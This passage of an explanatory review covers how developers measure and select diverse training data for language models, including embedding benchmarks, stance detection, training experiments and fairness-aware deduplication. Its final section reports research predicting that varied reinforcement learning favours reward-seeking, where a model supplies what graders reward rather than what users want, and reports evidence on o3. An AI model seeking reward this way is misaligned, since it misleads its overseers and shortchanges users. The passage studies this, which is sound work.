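| Threshold filter at 0.15, majority item scores higher | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Threshold filter at 0.15, minority item scores higher | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Semantic deduplication at 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quotas, three clusters | 45 | 35 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Quotas, five clusters | 22–23 | 22–23 | 22–23 | 22–23 | 10 |
| Tags for topics and needs | 50 | 17 | 3 | 30 | 0 |
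| Tags that also name positions | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Determinantal selection | 23 | 22 | 22 | 23 | 10 |
| Greedy NovelSum (approximate) | 40 | 15 | 15 | 20 | 10 |

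## Tests of whether measures and embeddings register a difference of viewpoint

Every row of that table depends on similarities invented for the example pool. A developer with real texts gets the similarities from an embedding model and the diversity score from a formula, and either can fail to reflect a difference of viewpoint. The score may barely change when a set becomes more varied, or the embedding may place opposing opinions so close together that their difference has little effect under any formula. Researchers have tested the formulas more systematically than the embeddings.

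### A benchmark for 21 measures

Su and colleagues built a benchmark, EmbDivBench, to find out what 21 embedding-based measures respond to. The names of these measures are confusing because papers can define them differently. For example, "Remote-Clique" means the sum of all pairwise distances in one paper and their average in another.

The benchmark changes variety, balance or disparity while holding the other two fixed. For variety, Su and colleagues made a series of five datasets with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 categories. For balance, they kept 50 categories and went from a dataset with equal numbers in each to one in which a single category has half the items. For disparity, they kept 50 equally large categories but drew them from 10 broad groups, then 20, and so on up to 50. Every dataset has 10,000 items, and they built each series five times with different random choices.

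The tests used two kinds of data. The simulated data are random points clustered around chosen centres, with no text, so the categories are exactly what the designers intended. The other datasets consist of sentences from English Wikipedia. Their categories are topics, such as anthropology, and their broad groups are domains, such as the humanities.

A good measure should put the five datasets of a series in the right order. Su and colleagues check this with Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. For each dataset, take the difference d between its true rank and its rank by the measure. With n datasets,

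ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

ρ is 1 for a perfect ordering and −1 for a reversed one. If a measure orders five datasets correctly except for swapping two neighbours, ρ is 0.9.

Six measures averaged at least 0.9 for all three properties on the simulated data, with little variation between repeats, but none did on Wikipedia text. The disparity score of the log-determinant, which is closely related to determinantal selection, fell from 1.00 to 0.24. The best measure in each of Su and colleagues' four families still did fairly well on Wikipedia text.

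| Measure | What it calculates | Average ρ on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Graph Entropy | How evenly each item's total distance is spread over the other items, by Shannon's formula | 0.88 |
| Cluster Inertia | Total squared distance from the items to the centres of their clusters | 0.85 |
| Chamfer Distance | Average distance from an item to its nearest neighbour | 0.82 |
| Vendi Score (order 1) | Effective number of items, from eigenvalues | 0.77 |

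Mean pairwise distance, the most commonly used measure, did poorly. Its average correlation on Wikipedia text was about half that on the simulated data, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. Its results also depended on the embedding model. It was weak on both variety and balance with one model, reasonable on both with another, and strong on balance but weak on variety with a third.

Su and colleagues counted a measure as specific to one property if it reached 0.9 on that property and stayed within 0.2 of zero on the other two. None of the 21 measures met this standard on either kind of data. A developer who sees a score rise therefore can't tell whether the set has gained a new type of text or only become more balanced. The score could rise while a rare type disappears, if the remaining types become more balanced.

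Disparity was the hardest property to measure. Graph Entropy scored 0.80 on it with the main embedding model but only 0.50 with another. Su and colleagues prefer a measure that adds up the lengths of the links in the shortest network connecting all the items, much as Faith's phylogenetic diversity adds up branch lengths. Averaged over three embedding models, it scored 0.70 on disparity, against 0.61 for Graph Entropy. They consider even this measure unreliable and call measuring disparity a pressing open problem. This is a problem for anyone who treats every text as its own type, because they have only disparity to go by.

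The benchmark leaves out several measures, including Leinster and Cobbold's, NovelSum and the Vendi scores of other orders. It also checks only how a measure ranks the datasets, not how much their scores differ. A measure could get a perfect correlation even if its scores hardly changed from one dataset to the next, and the problem in the example pool is that the minority view changes the score so little.

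### When the categories are topics

A high score on EmbDivBench shows that a measure can detect when a set of texts covers more topics, but not that it can detect different viewpoints. Two sentences that take opposite sides on assisted dying would belong to the same category in the benchmark.

In the example pool, Graph Entropy, the best measure overall, falls less when the pool loses one side of a debate than when it loses ten garbled texts. Using the topic similarities, with items of one type 0.02 apart, it falls by 0.2% if a developer replaces all 60 minority-view items with majority-view ones, and by 0.3% if the developer replaces the ten garbled texts with recipes. Mean pairwise distance falls by 0.6% in the first case and 2.3% in the second. Both results follow from the measures' formulas.

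Su and colleagues also ran the Wikipedia test with an embedding model trained to recognise writing style. As they expected, the measures could not capture semantic diversity, because the embedding did not represent the differences between topics. For the same reason, a better formula probably won't recover differences of opinion from an embedding that places texts by subject and mostly ignores which side they take.

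In *emb-diversity*, Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026) present a software tool that calculates 22 measures with any embedding the user chooses. They compared about 800 essays by people with a similar number by language models on the same topics. With an embedding of meaning, the mean pairwise distance was almost the same for both collections, 0.825 for the people and 0.824 for the models. With an embedding of style, it was 0.348 for the people and 0.089 for the models. A developer who measured only meaning would conclude that the models' essays were as diverse as the human ones. The tool has ready-made options for meaning and style but not for opinion, so a user who wants to compare opinions has to supply an embedding for them.

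### Do embeddings separate opposing stances?

*I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza* (Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil, 2024) reports that sentence transformers, a common kind of embedding model, are good at grouping texts by topic but poor at distinguishing opposing stances, or views, on the same topic.

Hanley and Durumeric (2023) make use of this in *TATA*. They needed pairs of news passages about the same topic, so they matched each passage with the one from another website that an ordinary embedding model rated most similar. They accepted pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.70, and the average in their training data was 0.796. The two passages did not have to agree. In Vera Pichardo's survey example, one undecided answer scored above 0.8 against statements from both ends of the scale. These figures come from different kinds of text, but they suggest that a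 general-purpose embedding can give two texts a similarity of 0.8 or more whether or not they agree.

The similarity of 0.9 between the two views in the example pool may therefore be somewhat high. Lowering it to 0.8 makes little difference, since deleting the minority view then reduces order-0 diversity by 1.6% instead of 0.7%.

A general-purpose embedding contains some information about stance. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) analysed conversations in which an AI argued for a position about social media or surveillance. A GPT model rated how much each of 1,209 turns agreed with the position, and two embedding models, one of them stance-aware, placed each turn along an axis for the topic. The GPT ratings correlated at 0.65 with the scores from OpenAI's general-purpose embedding and at 0.55 with those from the stance-aware one. A correlation of 0.65 would be very unlikely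 if the general-purpose embedding contained no information about stance.

But these scores used a separate axis for each topic, and someone has to know the question and its two sides before defining an axis. Ordinary cosine distance has no such axis, so it combines the difference in stance with differences in subject, vocabulary and style, which may be much larger.

The axes also worked much better for social media than for surveillance. The AI's turns all argued for the position, while the users' first turns mostly opposed it. The gap between the two groups' average scores was 1.42 standard deviations for social media but only 0.37 for surveillance. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen AI turn would score higher than a randomly chosen user turn about 84% of the time on social media and 60% on surveillance; guessing would give 50% on either topic. If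 ordinary distances are similarly uneven, a single threshold could keep both sides of one debate and drop a side of another.

Changes in opinion were harder still to detect. People whose turns moved towards the AI's position, as rated by GPT, tended to report a change of mind, though the correlation was modest. The embedding scores did not correlate significantly with what people reported.

A measure can also be less accurate for one side of a debate. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) found a moderate correlation between a stance-aware model's scores and human ratings of 100 messages about whether human activities cause climate change. The model accurately identified the messages that agreed most strongly, but its scores were noisier for sceptical ones. The test was small, and the raters were the paper's authors. Still, a selection method that used such scores would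 tend to misplace sceptics more often than people who agree.

### Dialect and culture

There is less evidence on dialect and culture. Nobody seems to have run a test like EmbDivBench with dialects or cultures as the categories, and Nguyen and Ploeger call the measurement of dialectal variation underexplored. They point out that data collection tends to favour standard varieties of a language, and that models trained mainly on those varieties often do worse on other texts.

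Selecting texts by embedding distance could wrongly exclude or favour a dialect. If an embedding model has seen little of a dialect, it might place all texts in that dialect close together because their shared dialect affects their position more than their content does. A threshold filter would then discard most of them as repeats. The model might instead scatter them far from everything else, and a method that favours distant items would select them for their spelling and grammar, whatever their content. Both are guesses, but a developer could test them by having speakers of a dialect rewrite a sample of texts in it and comparing the distances before and after.

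Dialects, like cultures and social groups, are also hard to count as types because they have no sharp boundaries. Nguyen and Ploeger note that categories such as race and gender are socially constructed and that datasets often oversimplify them.

### Two attempts to measure diverse opinions

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, trained models to consider a question from several roles, such as teacher and parent, before answering. To measure how much the roles' opinions differed, they first considered splitting each answer into one segment per role, embedding the segments and averaging the cosine scores over all pairs. They abandoned this method because the embedding was sensitive to word choice and did not fully capture differences in meaning.

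The replacement is odd because it averages eight measures of language that depend even more directly on wording, such as the share of distinct words, the variation in sentence length and the variety of function words. Three doctoral students rated 240 outputs for diversity, and the combined score agreed closely with their ratings. But because the questions were multiple choice, the researchers also counted opinions more directly, by the number of different options that appeared in an answer.

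The two measures can move in opposite directions. After a first round of training, answers to questions from an international opinion survey contained 1.91 different options on average. A further round that rewarded only correct answers lowered this to 1.73, yet the language score rose for all four models tested. The same happened on the other two sets of questions. A higher language score therefore does not prove that the answers contain more varied opinions, although the two can increase together. When training also rewarded the language score, the number of options on the survey questions rose to 2.07.

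Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, still used embeddings but was more careful about what went into them. Yao investigated how to get a wider range of opinions from language models that imitate groups of people. Seven models answered 100 open-ended questions from real users, with and without descriptions of the person to imitate, in three formats: single answers, longer interviews and group discussions.

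Yao had a language model extract every opinion as a separate sentence, and embedded these sentences rather than whole responses. This removes pleasantries, advice and facts, which would make a group discussion look different from an interview just because of its format. Human annotators checked 398 extracted sentences and accepted 98.2% of them. Yao then calculated the mean pairwise distance, the Vendi Score and the number of clusters, joining opinions whose average similarity was at least 0.65.

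Three corrections come from ecology or resemble its methods. The first adjusts for unequal sample sizes. Models without a persona produced an average of 338 opinions per question, while those with a 150-word life story produced 204. A larger sample usually contains more clusters, so ecologists use rarefaction, comparing random samples of equal size. Yao drew such samples 30 times and averaged the results. In these samples, the models with life stories produced 13–61% more clusters than those without. Counting all the opinions would have hidden part of this gain.

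Yao also separates the diversity within each collection of opinions from the difference between collections, which ecologists call alpha and beta diversity. Yao measures beta diversity by subtracting the average Vendi Score of two collections, weighted by their size, from the score of the two combined. If each collection has 10 effective opinions and they have nothing in common, the combined score is 20 and the result is 10. The result depends on how diverse each collection is, so two wholly different collections with 100 effective opinions each would get 100. Jost's approach to effective numbers would suggest dividing the combined score by the average instead, which gives 2 in both cases.

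Finally, Yao split a collection at random to estimate how many mismatches occur by chance. About 30% of the clusters in one half had no match in the other, compared with 79% between interviews and group discussions. Yao subtracts the chance level and concludes that about half the opinions in each format were really absent from the other. Without a random split for comparison, a developer comparing two training sets could easily mistake a 30% mismatch for evidence of different viewpoints.

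These corrections make the comparisons fairer, but they don't establish that a cluster is a viewpoint. If the sentences "Assisted dying should be legal" and "Assisted dying should not be legal" have a similarity above 0.65, they will probably fall into one cluster. Two different reasons for legalisation might form two clusters. The number of clusters may then be a useful measure of the range of considerations people raise, but it could miss their disagreement.

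Yao repeated the analysis with two other embedding models and found similar rankings of the conditions, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.96. This rules out a quirk of one model, but all three could share a weakness. Human judgments offer only limited support. In one comparison, a one-sentence occupation such as "elementary school teacher" had produced more diverse opinions on some models than a fuller demographic description. Annotators judged the occupation's response broader in 38.1% of cases and the fuller description's in 28.6%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

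### Repairing the similarities

The most direct fix is to train an embedding on stance. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that, for opinion mining, this is more efficient and robust than classifying texts. In the persuasion study, however, the stance-aware model agreed less with the GPT ratings than OpenAI's general-purpose model did.

Developers can also overcorrect by ignoring topic. Hanley and Durumeric train one embedding to bring together texts on the same topic and another to bring together texts with the same stance, whatever their topic. The second should place an essay in favour of assisted dying close to one in favour of nuclear power. A developer who selected data with the second embedding alone would keep supporters and opponents but could lose whole subjects. Hanley and Durumeric combine the two embeddings, which raised the best score on a standard test of recognising stances on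 unfamiliar topics from 0.723 to 0.771, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Wang, Shen and colleagues compare examples by how each would change a model's weights. This method could also fix the problem, but no one has tested it directly on opinions.

Explicit stance labels remove the need to measure distances. *Hidden Consensus* (2026), a study of human feedback, contains its own list of stances, including 116 for prompts, with names such as "pro-multilingual-inclusive-education". A developer can count such labels as types and give each a quota. Sentiment is a poor substitute for stance, because people can express approval of one thing in order to oppose another. Of the tweets about atheism examined in *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020), 60% had a positive tone, but 63% opposed atheism.

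Language models can assign stance labels fairly well. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) tested four models on Reddit posts about data centres, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The correction matters because a labeller who always chose "none" would be right on the 57% of posts that took no stance. The best model's average kappa with two human reviewers was above 0.6, while the reviewers' kappa with each other was 0.786. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) used a seven-step scale from "strongly against" to "strongly for" and checked the model's labels against one person's on 1,473 texts. Agreement was weakest for texts about abortion and for texts written by one family of models. Labels can therefore be poor on questions where minority views matter, even when average agreement is good.

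Even a modest error rate is a problem when one view is rare. Suppose a labeller assigns 10% of the texts for each view in the example pool to the other side. It correctly labels 54 of the 60 minority-view texts but also gives the minority label to 30 of the 300 majority-view texts. More than a third of the 84 texts with the minority label therefore argue for the majority view. If a developer selects 25 texts at random from each label, only about 16 of the 25 with the minority label will argue for the minority view.

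Labelling opinions only as "for" or "against" can also be too coarse. *Towards Quantifying the Distance between Opinions* (2020) includes a debate about whether Ireland should abolish the Seanad, the upper house of its parliament. Experts sorted the contributions into three opinions: abolish it, reform it, or keep it only until the lower house has been reformed. The last two both count as "against" abolition, so a dataset with only two labels could lose either of those opinions and still look complete.

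Another option is to group opinions by how people respond to them. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) groups simulated lawmakers by their votes on a bill, and counts a faction as covered by a proposed compromise if its members say on average that the text mostly represents them. Grouping by response would separate two opinions with nearly identical wording if different people supported them. However, it requires votes or ratings for every question, and the voters in this paper were language models.

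Developers can also keep several similarity matrices. For the example pool, they could have one each for topics, opinions, and the kind of reply a text calls for. They can then take the lowest value for each pair, so that two texts count as alike only if they are alike in every respect. If the two views have an opinion similarity of 0.1, and the at-risk messages have a reply similarity of 0.1 to both views, all similarities within the assisted-dying group become 0.1. That is low enough for the loss of the minority view to show clearly in the score. Multiplying the values instead gives similar results and is safer for the Vendi Score and determinants, because taking the lowest value can produce a matrix with negative eigenvalues, for which neither is well defined.

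The drawback of combining matrices is that each added matrix makes more texts count as different. If a developer adds one for style, rewordings of the same argument start to look valuable again. Calculating diversity separately for each matrix avoids this and shows which kind of diversity a set lacks, but the developer then has to decide how much loss in one kind is acceptable for a gain in another.

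### Naming the dimension first

Nguyen and Ploeger recommend choosing which dimensions of diversity matter for the task before measuring anything, because nobody can measure every dimension and a dataset doesn't need to be diverse in all of them. They also recommend saying whether the aim is more types, a more even spread across types, or greater differences between them. A set of political questions might need several considered positions on each question, in roughly equal numbers. A set of programming problems may not need any diversity of opinion.

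Naming a dimension also makes it possible to check the measure. Nguyen and Ploeger borrow several checks from the social sciences, which have long had to measure things that can't be observed directly, such as personality. One check tests whether a measure distinguishes groups that are known to differ. A developer could build two sets of texts about assisted dying that match in length, style and subject, with both views in one and only the majority view in the other. If the two sets score about the same, the developer shouldn't use the measure to protect minority views, however well it does on Wikipedia topics. Repeating the test on other questions would show whether the measure works for some, such as social media, but not for others, such as surveillance.

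Nguyen and Ploeger also warn against blindly optimising any diversity measure, because doing so can reduce qualities such as relevance. The garbled texts would still score high on a measure that passes the test for opinions.

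## Training experiments: average scores and losses to particular groups

Developers usually care more about whether the selected data produces a better model than about how a diversity score behaves. The direct test is to select several training sets, train the same model on each, and compare the results. Researchers usually report an average score on a general benchmark, which can rise even if the model gets worse for a small group of users.

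### Does a diversity score predict performance?

Yang and colleagues compared their score, NovelSum, with 11 older measures. They built 53 training sets of 10,000 examples each. Some came from the selection methods described above, some were random samples from a single source, and some repeated a small number of examples many times.

Yang and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3-8B on each set and tested it on two benchmarks of general helpfulness, MT-bench for longer conversations and AlpacaEval for single answers. GPT-4 graded both. The researchers expressed each score as the number of standard deviations above or below the average, then added the two numbers. A set that is one standard deviation above average on both benchmarks has a performance of 2.

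The table shows how closely some of the measures correlated with performance. Each figure is the average of Spearman's correlation and Pearson's, which measures how well the points fit a straight line. The last column comes from a repeat of the experiment with 25 sets and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B model.

| Measure | Correlation, Llama | Correlation, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Shannon entropy over clusters | 0.86 | 0.63 |
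| Cluster Inertia | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Vendi Score | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Facility location | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Total pairwise cosine distance | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Share of distinct words | −0.27 | −0.30 |

These correlations partly reflect how different the sets were. Llama's performance was −1.35 after training on sets made from only 100 distinct examples, −0.14 after training on samples from Dolly (a dataset written by one company's employees), and 1.20 after training on random samples from the combined pool. A developer who already has a good pool faces much smaller differences between sets.

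| Selection from the same pool | Performance, Llama | Performance, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Quotas for K-means clusters | 1.32 | 1.06 |
| K-center greedy | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| Facility location | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| Random choice | 1.20 | 0.87 |
| Repr Filter | 1.05 | 1.35 |

The threshold filter came last on Llama but second on Qwen, where random choice came last. Despite these reversals, the two best methods had the two highest NovelSum scores with both models. On Llama, selecting data to maximise NovelSum raised the MT-bench score from 6.18 out of 10 with random choice to 6.47, and the AlpacaEval score from 75.5% to 78.1%.

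### Why an average can favour common domains

NovelSum increases the distances between examples in dense parts of the pool, such as mathematics and code. Its correlation with performance on Llama was 0.97 with this density factor, 0.91 without it, and 0.76 with a factor twice as strong. The evidence for the factor is therefore largely that it helps NovelSum predict scores on two general benchmarks. One of them, MT-bench, includes mathematics and coding among its eight categories. A measure that gives extra weight to small differences between programming problems has an advantage on such a test, regardless of how it treats small differences between opinions.

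A benchmark average also weights each kind of question by how often it appears. Suppose a benchmark has the same mixture as the example pool, so that 60% of its questions are about cooking, 6% concern the minority view and 3% come from people at risk. A new selection method raises the cooking score by 3 points, lowers the minority-view score by 20 and lowers the at-risk score by 15. The average changes by

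0.60 × 3 − 0.06 × 20 − 0.03 × 15 = +0.15

A developer who looked only at the average would adopt the method.

The results for Farthest suggest that this is a practical concern. Farthest takes most of its examples from a small part of the pool, yet Yang and colleagues report that models trained on its selections performed well. The scores don't show whether the rest of the pool didn't matter for helpfulness or the two benchmarks barely tested what it covers.

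### Varying the instructions or the responses

Most methods select examples by their instructions, but training teaches the model to produce responses. In *From Macro to Micro*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore tested both. They collected 117,000 instructions from open sources and selected sets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 examples, varying the diversity of topics, tags or tokens in either the instructions or the responses. For each combination, they built a series of sets, usually seven, from the least to the most diverse the method could produce.

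They trained hundreds of models, mostly from Llama-2-7B, and compared their answers with those of a model trained on 10,000 random examples. A score of 50 means the two models did equally well. The table gives the fitted change in score from the least diverse set to the most diverse one.

| What varied | 10,000 examples | 20,000 examples | 30,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics of instructions | +2.37 | +1.67 | +1.45 |
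| Tags of instructions | +4.93 | +3.75 | +2.07 |
| Tokens in instructions | −5.45 | −2.83 | −1.80 |
| Topics of responses | +0.73 | +0.97 | +0.59 |
| Tags of responses | +3.61 | +1.71 | +2.00 |
| Tokens in responses | +5.35 | +6.68 | +10.06 |

More varied wording helped in the responses but hurt in the instructions, so "more lexical diversity" is bad advice unless it specifies which of the two should vary. The effect sizes in different rows are hard to compare because the most diverse set by topic and the most diverse set by token are not equally diverse.

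The experiment has little bearing on differences of opinion. Li and colleagues discarded the original responses and had one Llama-based model write new ones to even out quality, so a minority view in the originals could survive only if that model happened to reproduce it. The same model judged the results, although Li and colleagues report that it reversed only 8% of the verdicts of GPT-4 Turbo, the benchmark's usual judge.

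Their token method also leaves out tokens that appear fewer than ten times, because these tend to be names, loanwords or typing errors. Like #InsTag's removal of rare tags, this could discount a small community's own vocabulary.

### Coverage, difficulty and random choice

Another popular idea is that a model learns most from hard examples. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger tested five measures of difficulty, such as how little probability the model assigns to the correct answer. They trained Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on between 1% and 75% of three sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about everyday situations. Random selection was competitive throughout and often did best.

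Their explanation is that hard examples come from a narrow part of the pool, while a random sample covers all of it. To measure coverage, they group the pool into clusters and compare each cluster's share of the pool, P, with its share of the selected set, Q. The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The divergence is 0 when the set has the same cluster proportions as the pool and 0.693, its maximum, when the two share no clusters. Across the methods and set sizes, larger divergence was associated with lower accuracy (rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90). Randomly chosen sets always had the smallest divergence. Pandia and colleagues say they have not shown that coverage causes the better results.

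Coverage in this sense means resembling the pool, so it does little to protect anything rare. If each type in the example pool is a cluster, and a developer keeps the pool's proportions but replaces the six minority-view items in a set of 100 with majority-view ones, the divergence is only 0.022. Equal quotas for the five types, which give the minority view 22 or 23 places, have a divergence of 0.136. By this measure, removing the minority view is about six times better than giving it an equal quota.

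Pandia and colleagues' selection method differs from their measure. It makes as many clusters as there are items to select and picks one item at random from each, so an isolated item can form its own cluster. On the multiple-choice questions, this method did about as well as random choice. They then tried it on a sample of 50,000 examples from the more varied training data for Tulu 3. The table gives the scores of OLMo 2 7B after training on part of that sample, with the coverage method first and random choice second.

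| Benchmark | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 25% | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 61.6 / 60.9 | 62.6 / 61.2 | 62.7 / 61.6 | 62.1 / 61.9 | 62.6 / 61.7 | 62.2 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 48.6 / 47.4 | 48.8 / 48.8 | 49.6 / 48.5 | 48.9 / 49.6 | 48.4 / 48.2 | 48.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 30.5 / 30.8 | 31.8 / 36.5 | 34.9 / 31.1 | 39.6 / 36.4 | 40.2 / 37.5 | 45.9 |

Pandia and colleagues describe the coverage method as consistently better than the others. It beat random choice in 11 of the 15 comparisons, lost three and tied one. Its lead on exam questions averages less than a point. The programming scores are erratic, since the score for random choice fell from 36.5 to 31.1 when the training set doubled.

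The evidence against selecting for difficulty alone is stronger. A model trained on 1% of the data, chosen using one of the difficulty scores, got 7.5 on the reasoning test, compared with 47.4 for random selection.

These results do not fit easily with those of Yang and colleagues, who found that measures of how well a set represents the pool give too little credit to good sets of widely separated examples. Part of the disagreement may arise because Pandia and colleagues mainly compared random choice with methods that concentrate on hard examples, whereas Yang and colleagues compared several ways of spreading a selection out. Random choice was a hard baseline to beat in both studies.

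### Effects on later training

Developers often train a model in stages, for example on general instructions, then mathematics, code, reasoning and safety. In *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Zeng and Yang (2026) ask whether the data that works best at one stage harms the model later. They compared seven methods, each of which could keep 25% of the data at every stage. "Forgetting" in the table is the average fall from the model's best earlier score on a task.

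| Selection | Current task | Worst task | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 58.2 | 49.8 | 4.8 |
| Diversity | 59.5 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Quality scores | 61.1 | 44.9 | 7.5 |
| Largest effect on the model (gradient) | 62.4 | 41.7 | 9.4 |

Selecting data by quality score raised performance on the current task by 2.9 points compared with random selection, but lowered it on the worst task by 4.9 points. Selecting for diversity did slightly better than random selection on every measure, but its lead on the worst task was within the variation between repeated runs. The paper's own method, which also rewards coverage of earlier stages and likely future tasks, scored highest on the worst task, at 53.1.

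They explain the trade-off geometrically. Training moves the model's weights, and the score on the current task depends on only part of that movement. Suppose movement along the first axis raises the score on the current task and movement along the second raises the score on the next task. Updates of (1, 1) and (1, −1) then help the current task equally, but (1, 1) helps the next task and (1, −1) harms it. By the same reasoning, two training sets can improve the average answer equally but have opposite effects on answers to a small group's questions.

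The figures warrant caution because Yang, Zeng and Yang describe the model only as an "8B-class open LLM" and list candidate datasets without saying exactly which ones they used. Their groups are tasks, such as mathematics and code, so a good score on the lowest-scoring task does not show that the model treats minority views well.

### Counting by group: FairDeDup

An older experiment on images measured how selection affected groups of people. In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied the deduplication method SemDeDup using LAION-400M, a collection of image-caption pairs from the web, about 375 million of which were still available. They trained the same kind of image-and-text model on all the available pairs, on the half that SemDeDup kept, and on a half chosen by a fairer version of the method.

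From each set of duplicates, SemDeDup keeps the image furthest from the centre of its cluster. FairDeDup changes only how that image is chosen. The developer first describes the groups of people that should be represented. Slyman and colleagues did this by writing captions for 110 combinations of age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity. The algorithm tracks how well the images kept so far match each description. From the next set of duplicates, it keeps the image that best matches the least represented description.

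Slyman and colleagues also applied both methods to FACET, a smaller collection in which human reviewers had labelled the people shown, to see which images the methods kept. The first row of the table gives the share of images of people labelled as feminine, non-binary or another gender outside the masculine majority. The other rows, for the models trained on LAION-400M, give the gap in percentage points between two groups in how often the model recognises a person's occupation or role, averaged over 52 roles or for the role with the largest gap.

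| | All data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender minorities' share of FACET images | 32.92% | 31.91% | 32.29% |
| Gender gap, average | 10.4 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
| Gender gap, worst role | 30.3 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
| Gap between lighter and darker skin, average | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| Gap between lighter and darker skin, worst role | 35.4 | 34.2 | 32.0 |
| Gap between middle-aged and younger people, average | 6.3 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
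| Gap between middle-aged and older people, average | 9.8 | 9.6 | 8.7 |

Ordinary deduplication reduced the gender minorities' share by one percentage point, and the fairer version restored a little over a third of the loss. The shares for skin tone and age followed the same pattern. The change was small but consistent over ten repeats with different clusters.

In the trained models, SemDeDup widened both gender gaps and slightly narrowed the age gaps. FairDeDup did better than SemDeDup in most comparisons, but it produced a wider gap between middle-aged and younger people than either SemDeDup or the full data. In a separate test, the models retrieved photographs for captions such as "a photo of a smart person". With the full data, the more favoured gender got about 13% more of the top 1,000 places than its share of the collection would predict. The figure was about 17% with SemDeDup and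 13% with FairDeDup.

On six standard benchmarks, both deduplicated models scored within one percentage point of the model trained on all the data. A developer who checked only those benchmarks would have concluded that removing half the data had almost no effect on performance.

The published figures for the trained models have no margins of error, so the smallest differences may be due to chance. The shares in the first row also describe a different collection from the one used to train the models. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a loss of one percentage point in the data causes a gender gap of a particular size.

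FairDeDup's idea would carry over to text if a developer could describe the positions that a dataset should represent. However, FairDeDup only chooses which member of a group of duplicates to keep, and doesn't change what counts as a duplicate. If a majority and a minority view on assisted dying count as duplicates under the threshold, the algorithm can keep the minority text instead of the majority one, but it can't keep both.

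Slyman and colleagues identify two other weaknesses. The algorithm inherits the embedding model's biases, and it balances each cluster separately. If male and female dancers fall into different clusters, the algorithm can't balance one against the other. The same problem would arise with texts if the two sides of a debate fell into different clusters.

### Filters that run before selection

Earlier audits of web text found that automatic cleaning can remove text by or about particular groups. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) examined a large collection of web pages for pretraining. Its makers had removed every page that contained a word from a list of banned words. This filter removed text in African American and Hispanic-aligned English at much higher rates than text in White-aligned English, along with many harmless pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people.

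*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan et al., 2022) studied a filter of the kind that developers used to find well-written pages. Among American school newspapers, the filter favoured those from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. It was trained on examples of good writing that a developer had chosen, and had no explicit rule to prefer wealthy areas.

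Filters like these run before any diversity rule and limit what it can select. If a banned word removes all 60 minority-view items from a pool of 1,000, even a perfect rule can select only from the other 940, and a score calculated on those 940 does not show the loss.

Alignment datasets also pass through filters. Li and colleagues removed instructions based on their character encoding. Yang and colleagues used a language filter that dropped examples in which more than 80% of the text was neither English nor numbers. These choices make sense for an experiment in English, but in a product for users around the world they would determine whose messages the model learns from. A developer could easily check their effect by counting what each filter removes from each group.

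### When more variety changes what a model learns

So far the examples have been fixed texts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and training makes the ones with high scores, or rewards, more likely. Developers can make this training more varied by adding other kinds of task. Recent theoretical work suggests that this could be dangerous, even though it may seem likely to produce a better-behaved model.

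Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many tasks. One such strategy is reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader will reward and providing it, whether or not the user wanted it. An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* led to the same hypothesis. In that model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant by the end, even if it is very unlikely at the start.

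A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each training step multiplies the weight of a successful strategy by 1.02, and each task-specific strategy starts out a million times more likely than the general strategy of pleasing the grader. If all 1,000 steps use a single task, both strategies grow equally and the task-specific one remains much more likely. If the steps are divided equally among 100 tasks, each task-specific strategy grows for only ten steps, by a factor of 1.2. The general strategy grows in all 1,000 steps, by a factor of about 400 million, and becomes much more likely than any task-specific one.

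With a fixed budget, each added type of example leaves fewer examples of the others, and the model may learn one shortcut that covers all the types instead of learning how to handle each one. This prediction depends on the shortcut carrying over from one task to another and on graders rewarding it. If graders could always tell a thoughtful reply from one that only looks thoughtful, training the model to please them would do no harm.

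Evidence on whether real models learn to seek reward is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that later versions of OpenAI's o3 from one training run sided more with the grader than earlier versions. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a project done during a training course, tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3 and did not find it. Both projects compared a model at different points in its training. Testing the prediction about variety would require comparing models trained on few kinds of task with models trained on many, using the same amount of compute.

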